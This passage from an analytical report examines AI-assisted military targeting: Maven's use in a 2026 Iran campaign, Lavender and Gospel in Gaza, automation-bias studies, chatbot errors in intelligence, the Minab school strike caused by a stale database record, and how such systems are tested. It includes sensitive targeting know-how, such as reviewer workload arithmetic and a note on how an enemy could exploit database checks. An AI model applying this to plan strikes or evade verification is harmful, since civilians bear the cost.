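More often, though, strikes per day overstate the reviewers' workload, because planners prepare many targets long before a campaign. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the set of targets in Iran had taken months and in some cases years to plan (IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*). Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are already prepared, and a reviewer needs five minutes to confirm that nothing about each has changed. That takes 4,500 of the 14,400 available reviewer-minutes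 and leaves 99 minutes for each of the 100 new targets. The saving depends on reviewers really checking each prepared target, since a building's use can change after planners have filed it, as happened with the school at Minab.

### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to military fact sheets that Defense One (2026) collected. By 6 April, the 38th day, the total had passed 13,000 (CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026)). CENTCOM counted targets struck, each of which can take several weapons, but some later accounts give the figure as 13,000 strikes.

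Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the operation had used Maven to conduct strike missions against those 13,000 targets. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports his remarks and adds that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the software did. His statement establishes that Maven was used throughout the campaign, but not how many of the targets it found, how many it only displayed, and how many were on lists that predated it.

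Later accounts often omit this distinction. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US forces used Maven and the language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. However, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) cites a Washington Post report in which two people familiar with the process said the system proposed hundreds of targets, with coordinates and a ranking, while the US was still preparing for a possible strike. This account fits Caine's description better, and that timing would have given reviewers days or weeks instead of minutes.

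The pace after the first day suggests the same conclusion. Stanley said in a sworn statement that US forces had struck 2,000 targets within 96 hours, so the three days after the first averaged about 333 targets each. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, put the total at more than 5,500 (DefenseScoop (2026)), or about 460 a day up to then. The average over all 38 days was 342 a day.

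| Targets a day | Where the number comes from | Minutes for each, with 20 reviewers working 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | Average over the 38 days in Iran | 42 |
| 1,000 | First 24 hours in Iran | 14.4 |
| 1,500 | Pickler's estimate for Europe | 9.6 |
| 5,000 | Daily capacity claimed in the book *Project Maven*, as Kane and Chaudhry report it | 2.9 |

Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery gave a higher figure for the load on reviewers. He told CBS News in March (*How the military is using AI in war*) that US forces were processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day, striking most of them, and could turn around the next strike in under four hours. CENTCOM's totals imply somewhat fewer strikes than that, but the formula uses the number of potential targets, which no official source has published.

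Use of the software grew much faster than the number of people using it. Stanley (2026) told a congressional committee that users had increased fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold, so average consumption per user doubled. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of language models in Maven had risen by 4,425 per cent, to about 20 billion tokens (pieces of text averaging roughly three-quarters of an English word). Divided among the 100,000 users Harper reported in September, that would be about 150,000 words each that day, or ten hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Although much of this will be text the models took in rather than wrote, and a lot of it probably had nothing to do with targets, users could have reread only a small part of it.

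### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most specific claims about review times come from Israel's war in Gaza. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the Lavender system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to check that the person was a man. One officer said that, as a human, he had added nothing but a stamp of approval.

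At 20 seconds each, 20 reviewers could check all 37,000 names in a little over ten hours, but they would miss most of the errors that matter. They could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or police officer whose phone records resembled a fighter's.

According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the software wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, after which the military approved its wider use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection with an armed group. But one source said the length of the list kept changing, because it depended on the military's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering the threshold would normally raise the error rate too, so the figure from one sample can't be applied to every version of the list.

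The Israeli military rejected this account. It said in a statement published by the Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The statement included no review times or error rates. The six officers had direct knowledge and broadly agreed with one another, so the claim of very short checks is credible for at least some units and some weeks. But the officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the Israeli military has seen the records that would show how common those checks were.

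The public evidence on reviews of Gospel's proposals is thinner, and there appears to be no public error rate for the system. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that one of the military's AI systems, usually taken to be Gospel, produced about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously, which is roughly a 730-fold increase (Tech Brew). Abraham's earlier article, *'A Mass Assassination Factory'* (2023), quotes a source who said that staff had no time to examine a target in depth and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Judging staff this way would weaken a review even if they had plenty of time.

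### Automation bias and the opposite mistake

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured both with students on a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, most followed it, although their instruments were correct.

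People miss more of an automated system's failures when they have other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, asked volunteers to watch over an automated engine monitor while also steering and managing fuel. Those whose automation had been consistently reliable missed far more of its later failures than those whose automation had been erratic. Volunteers whose only job was to watch the monitor caught nearly all the failures. A reviewer with a queue of targets, a chat window and a telephone is much closer to the volunteers who had several tasks.

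*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) is the closest of these experiments to a targeting staff's work. Eighteen participants matched weapons to enemy targets in a simulation. One version of the software only organised the relevant information, while others recommended what to do (Maven does both). Reliable software of every kind made people faster. But when software that was right 80 per cent of the time made a mistake, participants' accuracy fell further if it had recommended an action than if it had only organised information. At 60 per cent reliability, both kinds of mistake lowered accuracy.

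Rice and Keller (2009), in *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure*, found that people in a hurry relied more on an automated aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable. That added reliance would make hurried reviewers do badly if an enemy had learned to deceive the aid.

People also reject good advice. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. The students tended to trust their own judgement over an aid's, and were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. The researchers' explanation was that people expect machines to be perfect and lose faith in them after seeing a few mistakes.

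In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave some of them advice from a human or an AI and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to follow it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. An introductory course could therefore make some reviewers worse by moving them from distrusting AI to trusting it too much.

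None of these participants was a serving targeting officer at the end of a 12-hour shift, and their mistakes in a simulation couldn't kill anyone. Fear of a terrible error might make officers more careful, while fatigue and months of correct recommendations might make them less careful. The experiments are good evidence that both kinds of mistake happen and that workload and the form of the advice affect them, but they can't be used to estimate how often people using Maven or Lavender make them. Hawley's account of Patriot crews who had learned to trust their system suggests that military training doesn't remove the problem.

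### What language models add

Maven's language models work on text and the labels that its recognition software produces. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections, interpret an enemy's intentions and help develop courses of action. They also search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries. An anonymous official at the agency claimed the language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition (CSIS).

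Reviewers now read a summary instead of the documents behind it. They can see in a picture that a box has been wrongly drawn around a shed, but a false sentence in a fluent summary looks like a true one, and they have to open the original report to find it. Even if each factual statement has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, 18 per cent of summaries with 20 statements would contain at least one error. That would be about 180 flawed summaries in a day with 1,000 targets.

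No public test appears to measure how often the current models on classified networks misstate the intelligence they summarise, so the true error rate is unknown. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark published in April 2025, on which language models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now well out of date, and recalling facts from memory is a different and usually harder task than summarising a supplied document.

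Outsiders can't be certain which model the US military used in Iran. In his sworn statement, Stanley credited a government version of xAI's Grok (Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war*). The Washington Post and Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, both cited people familiar with the operation who said it was Anthropic's Claude. CBS News also reported in March that Claude was the only large model then running on the Pentagon's classified systems. Stanley made his statement in a lawsuit that threatened the power supply of an xAI data centre, so the Pentagon had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The military may have used both models, but one model's error rate would be weak evidence of the other's.

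One reported case shows how an error can pass through a review. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with other classified and public information and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst used AI again to format this finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it (Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*). Commanders took it for an ordinary report. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation.

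All public accounts of this case are based on reporting by CNN, which spoke to four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before and US forces had no common rules for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

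The analyst passed on a conclusion without checking it, which was the first mistake a person could have prevented. The format made the next mistake more likely by removing any sign that a chatbot had written the text. Senior officials had a reason to look twice because boarding a Chinese ship was unusual and plainly dangerous, but one proposed target among 1,000 would seldom get a second look.

### Whether AI improves the check or empties it

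AI could give analysts more time to check targets. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Manson that AI did the initial screening in Iran so that analysts could concentrate on verification, and that the tools did not make targeting decisions. Stanley argues that people and machines make different mistakes and can catch each other's. The US Army test described earlier supports this argument, since analysts and software together did better than either alone.

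The benefit depends on what a force does with the time it saves. If the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell had worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, they would have had 24 person-hours for each target. By Cukor's estimate, only 3 per cent of that, about 43 minutes, would have been analysis. Twenty people working the same hours on the same targets, with software that gathered all the data perfectly, would have 14.4 minutes for each. They would need 40 more people to match the old cell's analysis time. Cukor's percentages were a rough impression, and the 2003 cell may never have faced such a load, but the example shows how a force can automate the tedious work and still check each target less.

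Critics think human review is already failing to keep pace. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, as saying that the time operators had to review intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. He said that forces deploy these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality" (Arms Control Association). These are informed warnings rather than measurements, since neither critic gave a review time or took part in the campaign.

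When a system proposes more targets, the number wrongly approved can grow faster than the number proposed, because hurried reviewers miss a larger share of the errors. Suppose that 10 per cent of proposals are wrong. With 500 proposals a day, reviewers have time to catch 80 per cent of the errors, and they approve ten wrong targets. If proposals double to 1,000 a day and reviewers catch only 40 per cent of the errors, they approve 60 wrong targets, six times as many.

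The share of wrong proposals may rise as a war goes on. In July, Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to sources quoted by Axios, which O'Connor cites. Software that keeps proposing the best remaining candidates after that will offer weaker ones, and by the earlier base-rate arithmetic, a larger share of them will be wrong.

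Reviewers sometimes also have to establish facts that the software does not assess, such as who is in a vehicle. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor, who lost an arm, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people had too little time or information to establish who was in it.

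Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017 and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The US still keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so his analysis can't show that the software increased harm either.

Light human review is sometimes the right choice. US special operations crews over Iran used an AI system that warned aircraft of threats, with people supervising it instead of handling every message (Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Their commander said this cut the delay from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds (The Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*). A false warning usually causes only a detour, while a late one can lead to the loss of the aircraft. For a strike on a building, an error is worse than a delay, because the building will still be there in an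 hour.

Joseph Chapa, a researcher in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told Newsweek that forces use these systems to speed up decisions but have to slow down to make sure the results are correct, according to Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article. A commander can limit the delay by doing a quick check for a missile launcher that is about to fire and a long one for a fixed building in a town.

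### Signs that reviewers are really checking

Average minutes per target can hide very short reviews. If reviewers spend an hour on each of 200 difficult targets, 2,400 of their 14,400 minutes remain for the other 800, or three minutes each. A force should record how long each review took and examine the shortest ones, especially those done late in a shift. It should also record whether the reviewer opened the original image or report, since someone can leave a summary on the screen for ten minutes without checking anything.

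The rate at which reviewers reject proposals is useful but ambiguous. If they reject 1 per cent, either the software is excellent or they are approving almost everything without checking properly. Agreement between people and software is a flawed goal for the same reason, because it would rise if the software improved but also if tired analysts stopped looking. Pickler said the US Army wants its analysts and a new AI system to agree on as many as 90 to 95 per cent of targets. The Israeli military has said it aims for a complete match between Gospel's recommendation and the person's identification.

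A force can tell real agreement from deference by having some analysts judge a sample of targets before they see the software's answer. If these analysts agree with the software 80 per cent of the time and ordinary reviewers agree 95 per cent of the time, the gap suggests that many of the approvals come from deference. Staff can also plant targets they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch, but only in exercises, because false targets in a live list would be far too dangerous. They should also plant correct targets that look doubtful, because otherwise a team that rejects everything unusual would get a perfect score.

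These methods still miss errors that reviewers and software share, such as those caused by an outdated map. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those assumptions faster. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so developers rarely build them.

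## Checking the age of target data: the Minab school strike

Lewis's point about unchallenged assumptions applies to the best-known targeting error of the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US target database still classified the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. The record had once been correct, but nobody had updated it. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against a stale record like this will find that the two match.

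The Pentagon has investigated the strike but hasn't published its report. Most public knowledge of the investigation comes from two articles by Bloomberg's reporters in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and, three months later, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Both rely on anonymous sources, including officials directly involved in the investigation. Outsiders can check the school's history in satellite images and identify the weapon from its fragments, but can't check what happened inside CENTCOM.

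### From naval compound to first-day target

The school building was originally part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built around the school, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. Bloomberg used commercial satellite images to date the end of this work to 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026), which drew on about 40 satellite images spanning 25 years, also found that the school had its own street entrance.

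Admiral Cooper said in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). The compound next door may well have been active. That would make the compound, but not the walled-off school, a lawful target.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and noted this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database staff use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without correcting the entry. This account comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

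The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often update it by hand. The Pentagon plans to replace it with MARS, which will automate more of the work, but is years behind schedule. The Los Angeles Times reports that both are now in use and that MIDB is still the authoritative source under Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026. MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists. A school recorded there as a naval building would probably be missing from the no-strike list too, so comparing the two lists would not reveal the mistake.

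The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery. Those pictures would date from about 2019, when the paint and the football pitch were already there. Newer pictures alone might therefore not have prevented the strike, because somebody also had to check whether the old label still matched the picture.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left planners less time to finalise targets. CENTCOM officers reportedly created coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated classification of the site without checking it against current images. The uncorrected record also went into the Maven Smart System, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the investigation said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. They have not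 said publicly whether Maven's ranking or the people using it put the site on that day's list.

The military still had chances to catch the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who said reviewers would normally look at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A commander can also order target vetting, an optional process in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting before the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", but it is unclear whether CENTCOM started the process, according to The Decoder.

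Specialists in reducing civilian harm could also have reviewed the site, but officials involved in the investigation said none did. Such a review was not mandatory, though it had become routine. The Pentagon had built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, and the programme once had 200 people, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts left fewer than 20 across several teams and reduced CENTCOM's team from ten to one, although the command refilled a few posts during the Iran operations. Rose and Allam (2026) found in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that all the top commanders Hegseth had polled in 2025 wanted to keep the programme intact.

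The officials attributed the missing review to the staff cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. By August the Pentagon was considering partially restoring the programme. Refilling the posts would reverse staff cuts but would not ensure that the team was involved in planning.

The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Between 170 and 264 students were at the school. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. Just Security reports three hits, the second on a prayer room where the principal had moved the children after the first. If so, it matters whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles, but no public account covers this.

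Human Rights Watch concluded from the damage that accurate guided weapons had struck separate buildings across the site, including the school. The weapons therefore appear to have worked as designed, and the error was in the choice of target.

### How many people died

The prosecutor in Minab gave the most detailed count, putting the final toll at 156 in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the breakdown: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Of the students killed, 73 were boys, although many accounts call it a girls' school. In September a UN fact-finding mission gave a toll of at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

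| Who gave the count | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 students |
| Iranian officials, cited by Reuters in May | More than 175 | Not given separately |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| UN mission, September | At least 156 | Most of the dead |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

A total of about 156 is the best supported, because the prosecutor itemised it and later counts came closer to it. But it is not fully independent. The prosecutor works for a government at war with the United States, the UN figure may rest partly on the same Iranian records, and Iran's internet shutdown kept Human Rights Watch from interviewing witnesses safely.

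### The inquiries and the unpublished report

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM, Fox News reported. The White House had already said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The investigators submitted their work in April. By October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon appears not to have released it by early December. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions meant to force the Pentagon to hand over or publish the report.

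A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. But President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

The UN mission reached a much firmer conclusion, finding that US forces had aimed at the school building and rejecting the possibility of an accidental hit during the attack on the base, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Aiming at the building does not necessarily mean that US forces knew it was a school, and much of the mission's criticism concerns verification. The mission said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence".

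In an earlier analysis, Just Security also said that the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and doubted that relying on such old data could meet that standard. But it thought a war crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman responded by attacking the record of the UN Human Rights Council. That response doesn't answer the criticism about verification.

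### Bad records, trust in Maven or haste

Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the compound would have come from a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Their account fits the first half of the sequence well, because the classification was wrong long before anyone loaded it into Maven. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target.

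Albergotti's article also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Even a scan of Iranian business listings found it. That shows software could have found the error if someone had given it that task. But AI-enabled software handled the record in February, and no public account mentions a warning. The article appeared on 18 March, six months before officials described what staff had expected of Maven.

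Those officials said that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. This would be automation bias, and it could explain why so many people passed along an old label in the last days before the war. The officials didn't know why staff expected this, and they haven't publicly identified a check that anyone skipped because of it. Maven also could only have found contradictions in the data it received, and the analyst's remark may not have been among its more than 150 data inputs.

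A Palantir spokesperson replied in the second Los Angeles Times article that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no indication that the software failed. This is compatible with the officials' account, because software can work as its contract specifies while its users rely on it to do something else. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that such misunderstandings are not uncommon.

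After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work says the functions have already caught some anomalies. Palantir built them within about seven months, so at least part of this check was technically feasible. No public figures show how many stale records the functions miss or how many sound ones they flag. Staff now have much better reason to expect a warning, so any stale record the functions miss is more dangerous.

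Haste and the loss of reviewers can't explain how the record became outdated. Staff had looked at the building several times since 2019, when no war was rushing them and, for most of that time, Hegseth's cuts had not yet happened. Haste better explains why nobody caught the error in February. If a civilian-harm review takes two hours, ten people working 12 hours a day could review 1,000 targets in about 17 days, while one person would need 167. Officials cited by Bloomberg said it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school. It probably would have, because these teams map the civilians around a target and the school had been visible online for years.

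The evidence is strongest for the database error, which satellite images independently support. Without that error, the school would probably not have become a target. The claim about reliance on Maven comes entirely from anonymous officials, and those who saw the investigation may have had reasons to spread the blame. The staff cuts are well documented, but their effect on this strike is an inference. The unpublished report could settle much of this by showing who opened the target file in the last 48 hours, which pictures they saw and whether target vetting ever began.

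None of these explanations excuses the command. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field for two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

### Four questions to ask of each record

A force can check any target list for the same weakness by asking four questions about each record. The answers for Minab come from the accounts above.

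| Question | The Minab record |
|---|---|
| How old is the evidence for the classification? | It predates the separation of the school, so it was about ten years old |
| When did someone last confirm it independently? | No confirmation is public; several reviews left the entry unchanged |
| Which sources could contradict it, and does the system receive them? | The analyst's remark had no link to MIDB; commercial images and the school's online presence were open to anyone |
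| Who has the job of looking? | The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the classification and CENTCOM was responsible for the target, but some staff expected Maven to find problems |

An age check must use the date of the evidence, not the date of the last edit. If staff copied a 2012 classification into a new system in February 2026, the entry could carry a date from that month even though nobody had re-examined the building. Keeping separate dates for the picture, the classification and the database entry would show when the evidence is older than the entry.

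A check confirms a target's classification only if it could have shown that the classification was wrong. Rereading the same record can't do that, and neither can a legal review that accepts the record's label as fact. A new satellite image helps if the analyst has to identify the building before seeing its old classification. Two databases that copy from each other should count as one source.

The answer to the last question needs to be a person's name, since a team can easily assume that the software or another agency is responsible. Checking may take less time than planners fear. At half an hour per target, 20 people working 12-hour days could check 1,000 targets in just over two days. That is close to the normal window for a last review, though the same people would have had other work in the final days before a war.

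### Why stale entries do more harm on a longer list

Outdated target data was a problem long before Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. In 2017 intelligence staff began updating several thousand targets in North Korea, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. A force therefore can't count on updating a neglected target list after a crisis has begun.

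The share of stale records grows with the time since anyone checked them. If 0.5 per cent of buildings on a list change to civilian use each year, the stale share after *n* years is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

That gives 2 per cent after four years and 3.4 per cent after seven. The same share leads to more wrong strikes as the number of targets rises. At 2 per cent, a list of 100 targets contains two buildings with stale data, and a list of 1,000 contains 20.

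The increase is steeper if the number of reviewers stays the same. In the table below, reviewers have time to recheck 200 targets before the attack, they catch 90 per cent of the stale entries among those, and the force strikes everything else on the list.

| Targets on the list | Stale entries | Targets rechecked | Stale targets struck, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 4 | 200 | 0.4 |
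| 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 16.4 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 200 | 36.4 |

A fivefold increase in targets, from 200 to 1,000, produces 41 times as many wrong strikes because most of the extra targets get no second check. Nobody outside the US military knows the real share of strikes that are wrong. One known error among the first day's roughly 1,000 targets would be 0.1 per cent, but that is a minimum, since a mistaken strike on a disused warehouse attracts little attention.

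Reviewers can catch more stale entries without extra staff by checking the oldest records first. If 10 of the 20 stale entries on the 1,000-target list are among the 200 oldest, checking those 200 would catch nine of them and leave 11 stale entries on the list.

Software could help more if it can access sources that might contradict the record. Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing records with public sites such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines in June. Suppose such a check flags 80 per cent of the stale entries and 5 per cent of the sound ones. It would flag 65 records on the 1,000-target list, few enough for the reviewers to examine them all, and 5.6 stale targets would remain instead of 16.4. Reviewers would also have time to check a sample of the records that the software did not flag.

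An enemy could exploit the same check by registering a missile depot as a school. So when the database and a public map disagree, the system should hold the strike until a person has examined current evidence, but it shouldn't automatically remove the target from the list.

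## Testing a system before it is fielded

Each check so far deals with one way a system can fail. Several failures can happen at once, so a force has to test the whole system with its crew before relying on it.

One successful demonstration doesn't show that a system is ready to be fielded. Defence officials often describe maturity with technology readiness levels, which run from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in use. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7, a prototype working in the field, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want "justified confidence" instead, based on measured results across many conditions, including with people using the system.

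### The task and the tolerable failure rate

Testers should describe the task so precisely that two observers would agree on whether the system did it. For example, they could replace the vague "defeats drone swarms" with "stops at least 27 of 30 propeller drones that arrive within three minutes, without firing at a friendly aircraft."

The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of failure. Browne and Bailey point out that a 5 per cent error rate may be acceptable in software that only makes recommendations but not in software that controls a lethal weapon. Most systems need separate limits for different kinds of failure. A commander might accept a battery that misses one drone in ten, but not one that fires at one friendly aircraft in ten. Commanders should set these limits before the test, because it's tempting to call an 8 per cent failure rate acceptable once an expensive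 programme has produced it.

### Raising the load and adding countermeasures

Testers should keep increasing the size of the raid until performance breaks down, even beyond the number specified in the contract. For the hypothetical battery described earlier, with time for 36 shots at a kill probability of 0.8, the expected number of drones that get through is almost zero in a raid of 20, about 1.8 in a raid of 30 and 11.2 in a raid of 40. If five get through in a trial with 20, a shortage of shots doesn't explain it, and the testers should look at the radar tracks, the software and the crew. Most of the drones in a large raid can be simulated, as long as testers check the simulation against some live flights.

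Testing countermeasures one at a time shows what each one does, and combining them shows how they interact. The combined effect can be much worse than the separate results suggest. For example, an attack drone might hit its target in 80 per cent of undisturbed runs, and in 70 per cent under either jamming or smoke alone. If the two effects were independent, it would hit in about 61 per cent of runs with both. But when smoke breaks the software's lock, the pilot normally steers the drone around for another attempt, and jamming prevents that, so the true figure could be 20 per cent.

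Live tests can't cover every combination of countermeasures and load. Five countermeasures, each either on or off, give 32 combinations, and three levels of load raise that to 96. Even the modest claim explained below requires at least 59 runs per combination, or 5,664 in total. Testers can try all 96 in simulation and save the live runs for the combinations where the system does worst.

### An opposing team and ordinary operators

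A fixed list of countermeasures contains only those the testers thought of. An opposing team, like the one DARPA is building for SABER, should have a goal, such as getting five drones through, and be free to watch what happens and try something else. The National Academies recommend that such teams work very closely with testers, so that later tests cover the weaknesses the teams find.

Testers should record how long the team took to find a method that worked, how much that method cost, and how long the developers took to fix the weakness. A good average score means little if the team beat the system in two days with $200 worth of netting. Even if the team finds nothing in two weeks, an enemy with more time or better access to the software might still succeed.

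The operators should be ordinary crews with ordinary training, some at the end of a shift, rather than the maker's engineers, who know which warnings to ignore and how to restart a frozen display. But a test with one ordinary crew can't separate the software's mistakes from the crew's, which was a difficulty with the 2006 Patriot test. Running the same scenarios with an expert crew, and with the automation switched off, would help to separate them.

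Two systems with the same failure rate can also differ in how much harm their failures do. Suppose two guidance systems each miss in five out of 100 runs. One dives into an empty field when it loses its target, while the other searches for a new target and twice selects a friendly vehicle. For every failure, testers should record the system's inputs, its confidence level, whether it gave a warning, and how long the crew took to notice.

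### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

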